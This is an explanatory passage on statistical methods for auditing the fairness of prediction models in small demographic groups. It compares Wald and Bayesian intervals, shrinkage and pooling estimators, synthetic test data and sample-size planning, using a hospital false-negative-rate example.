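Auditors often declare a violation when the gap between groups exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, whatever the size of the group. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Ferrara and colleagues replaced the threshold with a significance test. They mainly studied statistical parity, the difference between the share of a group that gets a favourable prediction and the share of everyone else who does. If these shares are p and q, and the two sets contain n and m people, the 95% interval for a large group is

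gap ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

The auditor reports a violation if this interval, called a Wald interval, excludes zero. The formula fails in small groups because p(1 − p) is zero whenever all members get the same prediction. Bootstrapping, which recalculates the gap on random resamples, also fails, as it did in the COVID-19 audit.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian interval instead. They sort everyone into four cells by group membership and prediction, and start from a uniform prior over the share of people in each cell. They then draw many sets of shares from the posterior distribution and calculate the gap for each set. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval. The table shows both kinds of interval for four groups in US census data, using a model that predicts whether someone has a high income.

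| Group size | Wald interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

For the group with only two people, the Wald interval is about one percentage point wide and would lead the auditor to report a violation.

The method uses the Wald interval when all four cells contain at least 30 people, and the Bayesian interval otherwise. Changing this minimum makes little difference once it is at least 10. Over 20 random splits of the census data, the total number of violations fell from 1,159 with a minimum of 1 to 1,098 with a minimum of 10, then stayed between 1,096 and 1,098 for every minimum up to 1,000. An auditor could therefore use the Bayesian interval for every group and reach almost the same verdicts.

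Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed threshold of 0.1 on the census data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. In COMPAS, one small group's estimated gap exceeded the threshold in every split, but its intervals were too wide to rule out a gap of zero. In the census data, the test detected a gap for one large group even though the estimate was below the threshold. Because the true gaps are unknown, these experiments can't establish how often each rule is right.

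The method also works for the FNR if the auditor includes only people who had the outcome. Ferrara and colleagues tried this, and the intervals were wider because fewer people remained. In the running example, the model missed 6 of the small group's 12 cases. Suppose it also missed 60 of the majority group's 200 cases. The Bayesian interval for the gap in FNR then runs from about −0.06 to 0.46, which includes zero, so the auditor cannot declare a violation. With 7 misses in the small group, the interval would just exclude zero. But if the true rates are 0.50 and 0.30, a sample of 12 cases contains at least 7 misses only about 39% of the time, so the test would usually fail to detect a gap as large as 20 percentage points.

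"No violation" is also a poor summary of what the auditor has learned. The same posterior distribution gives a probability of about 93% that the small group has the higher FNR. The hospital would learn much more from a report of this figure and the interval than from the verdict alone.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate that, if 90% of people overall get an unfavourable prediction, the test cannot show that the model disadvantages a group of fewer than 35 people, even if every member gets one.

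### Pooling across groups

The rest of the audit sample can make a small group's estimate more precise if groups resemble one another. In *Model-based metrics* (2021), Miller, Gatys and colleagues fit an evaluation model, which describes how risk scores are distributed among people with and without the outcome. In a simple version, scores follow a normal distribution whose mean is a sum of effects for age, sex and race. A group's FNR is the share of its cases' score distribution below the cut-off. Every case in the sample helps estimate these effects, so older men and younger women provide information about older women.

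Part of the gain comes from using scores instead of counts. A patient who scored just below the cut-off and one who scored far below it both count as misses, but their scores give different information about where the group's other cases probably lie. If the scores are normally distributed and half of the cases fall below the cut-off, using the scores reduces the variance of the FNR estimate by 36%, even without pooling. In the running example, the standard error would drop from 0.144 to 0.115.

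Miller and colleagues tested the method on a readmission model for diabetes patients. They treated the error rates among 96,229 admissions as the truth and tried to estimate them from samples of 5,000. Their estimates were more accurate than plain counts, especially for small groups. But in simulations where the effect of one characteristic depended on another, an evaluation model that omitted this interaction did worse than counting. The researchers recommend checking the evaluation model against a curve fitted to each group separately, and using counts instead if the curve predicts new scores better. With 12 cases, this check would detect only a serious failure.

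Researchers later found better ways to pool data across groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) model the error rate instead of the scores. Their regression includes an effect for each race, sex and age band, and one for each combination of the three. A penalty shrinks these effects unless the data support them. Herlihy and colleagues used the same diabetes data, in samples of 5,000 patients divided into 32 groups, almost half of which had fewer than 25 patients.

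Structured regression and two older shrinkage methods, James–Stein and empirical Bayes, were much more accurate for small groups than either counting or model-based metrics. Model-based metrics gave the narrowest intervals, but these contained the true value too rarely. Structured regression gave intervals up to 20% narrower than those from counting, and their coverage stayed close to the stated level. Counting would need 56% more cases, such as 19 instead of 12, to narrow its intervals by 20%.

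### How pooling can hide an unusual group

Most shrinkage methods average a group's own estimate with a rate that they predict from the other groups. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use a model from survey statistics in which the weight on the group's own estimate is

σ² ÷ (σ² + d)

Here σ² is the variance of the true rates around their predicted values, and d is the sampling variance of the group's estimate. The noisier the estimate, the more it moves towards the other groups.

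Suppose the majority group has so many cases that its FNR of 0.30 is known almost exactly, while the small group has only 12 cases. If the auditor expects true rates to differ by about 0.10, σ² is 0.01 and d is about 0.02, so the small group's own estimate gets a weight of one third. The table shows the average effect of moving that estimate towards 0.30.

| Small group's true FNR | Average pooled estimate | Bias | Relative MSE |
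|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 0.96 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 2.11 |

The pooled estimate is more accurate than counting unless the small group is very unusual. But it reduces every gap to a third of its true size, which is a serious problem in an audit meant to find gaps. At a true FNR of 0.50, the total error is about the same as with counting, but the auditor would report an average gap of 0.07 instead of 0.20.

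In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) warn that their own shrinkage method is biased towards "*less disparity*, which could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness". On two of three single-dataset tests, the method was significantly more accurate than structured regression and the other methods they tried, with the largest gains in small groups.

This bias shrinks toward zero as the group's sample grows, unlike the bias of the reformulation that uses the overall error rate. With 120 cases and a true FNR of 0.50, the group's own estimate gets a weight of 0.83 and the bias is −0.03.

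The auditor also has to choose σ² or estimate it from the variation between groups. When every estimate is noisy, real variation is hard to tell from chance, and the estimated σ² can be zero. Every group then gets the same rate, apart from any differences that the regression predicts. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in FNR between the groups in their diabetes data. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model performed equally well for every group. An auditor who published only the pooled rates could easily give the impression that it did.

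Shrinkage without external data, like shrinkage towards it, can reduce the total error while increasing one group's error. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials with 25 subgroups. In one scenario, giving every subgroup the overall treatment effect produced a lower total error than analysing each separately. The resulting 95% intervals contained the true effect 88% of the time on average, but only 15% of the time in the worst-affected subgroup. Partial shrinkage is less extreme, but an auditor should still check how it performs for unusual groups as well as on average.

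### Synthetic test data

Another way to use the rest of the sample is to create artificial patients. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the audit sample and use it to generate many new records for the small group. They then run the prediction model on these records and calculate its performance as usual.

Generating synthetic cases adds no new information about the group. With 3,000 synthetic cases, the counting error nearly disappears, but the generator learned what the group's cases look like from the same 12 patients and any patterns it carried over from other patients. In effect, the method pools the group's data with everyone else's without an explicit weight, so the auditor cannot easily see how far the group's estimate has moved towards the others.

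Synthetic data can still improve accuracy. On five medical and financial datasets, van Breugel and colleagues used it to reduce the average error of estimates for intersectional groups by 41% compared with counting errors directly. They measured uncertainty by training several generators and comparing the results. The resulting intervals contained the true value more often than those from bootstrapping or model-based metrics. But every generator learns from the same people, so differences between generators do not directly measure the chance that those people were unusual. They also warn that the method may fail when a group has only a handful of samples, as is true of many groups that need it most.

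A recent study supports using synthetic data to audit small groups, but its design favoured the synthetic data. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) audits a model that detects COVID-19 on chest scans, in ten groups defined by sex and age. It estimates the model's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing, from synthetic images and from a small real test set, and compares both estimates with the value from a large real test set. In groups with few real images, the estimates had an average error of 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with the small test set. In well-sampled groups, the synthetic images did worse, with an error of 0.178 against 0.070.

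However, the generator was trained on 62,829 real images, while the small test set contained 16,761. Roughly 70% of the images in the large test set, which served as the ground truth, probably came from the generator's training data. An auditor with only the small test set could not have built this generator, so the results provide little evidence about what synthetic data can do without a larger real dataset.

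Synthetic data can also protect patients' privacy. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that fairness measures on private synthetic data differed from those on the original data by less than 0.1 on average. That is reassuring for a rough check, but an error close to 0.1 would be as large as many of the gaps auditors look for.

### A wide interval or a narrow one

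The case for pooling is that a wide interval, even a correct one, can leave a group unprotected, because the hospital may never investigate if every audit of that group ends without a significant result. Miller and colleagues present their method as a middle ground between collecting more data and giving up on reliable conclusions about the smallest groups.

A narrow interval around a pooled estimate can do more harm than a wide one. Suppose the small group's true false negative rate is 0.50 and the auditor reports 0.37. The hospital would probably conclude that the group fares only slightly worse than the majority. An interval from 0.25 to 0.75 would at least show how uncertain the estimate was.

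When the interval is wide, the decision to accept or reject a model depends on who bears the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who accepts a model unless the data show that it falls below a standard, and a pessimist, who rejects it unless the data show that it meets the standard. Suppose the model must detect at least 60% of cases in every group, and it detects 6 of 12 in one group. Himmelreich and colleagues' 90% interval for that group's detection rate runs from 26% to 74%. Because the interval includes 60%, the optimist would accept the model and the pessimist would reject it.

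The optimist's rule can reward a hospital for having little data, because sparse data make poor performance hard to prove. In tests on benchmark datasets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that the optimist's measure generally improved as they added training data, which made the models more accurate. Labelling more patients for an audit does not improve a finished model, so this result does not remove the concern.

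For a hospital model that can leave sick patients without care, it is safer to base decisions on the pessimist's rule with an internal-only interval. Pooled estimates are more useful for describing performance across many groups, where the aim is a low total estimation error. They are poorly suited to judging whether one small group is unusual, because pooling builds in the assumption that the group is probably similar to the others.

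### Collecting more outcomes from the group

The most reliable way to narrow the interval is to find more group members with the outcome. To estimate an FNR of p to within 0.10 with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ 0.10²

cases. If p is 0.5, this is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96. The Wilson interval needs slightly fewer, about 92. A rate of 0.3 would need 81 cases and a rate of 0.2 would need 61, but the true rate is unknown, so it is sensible to plan for 0.5. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take four times as many cases, about 384.

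At an outcome rate of 12%, finding 96 cases requires labelling about 800 group members. If 100 already have labels, reviewing the other 700 at 10 minutes per record would take about 117 hours, which is feasible for many hospitals if the records exist.

A rare group may not have enough patients for a reliable estimate. The COVID-19 audit included only about 55 American Indian or Alaska Native patients from roughly 15 months. At that pace, it would take around 18 years to reach 800 patients, about 96 of whom would have the outcome at a 12% rate.

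An auditor who wants to know only how the model performed on a fixed set of past patients needs fewer labels. If the group had 150 cases in that set, labeling a random 59 would give the same margin of 0.10, and labeling all 150 would leave no sampling error. The result might not hold for future patients.

As with semi-supervised audits, the new labels must come from a random sample of the group. When Kawano and colleagues sampled user-rejected chatbot responses at about twice the rate of other responses, adding more labels did not remove the bias in estimated satisfaction.

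Detecting a large gap takes fewer cases than measuring the FNR precisely. If the true rates are 0.50 and 0.30 and the auditor knows the majority's rate almost exactly, about 44 cases from the small group give an 80% chance of a significant result. If 12% of the group has the outcome, the auditor needs to label about 370 members instead of 800.
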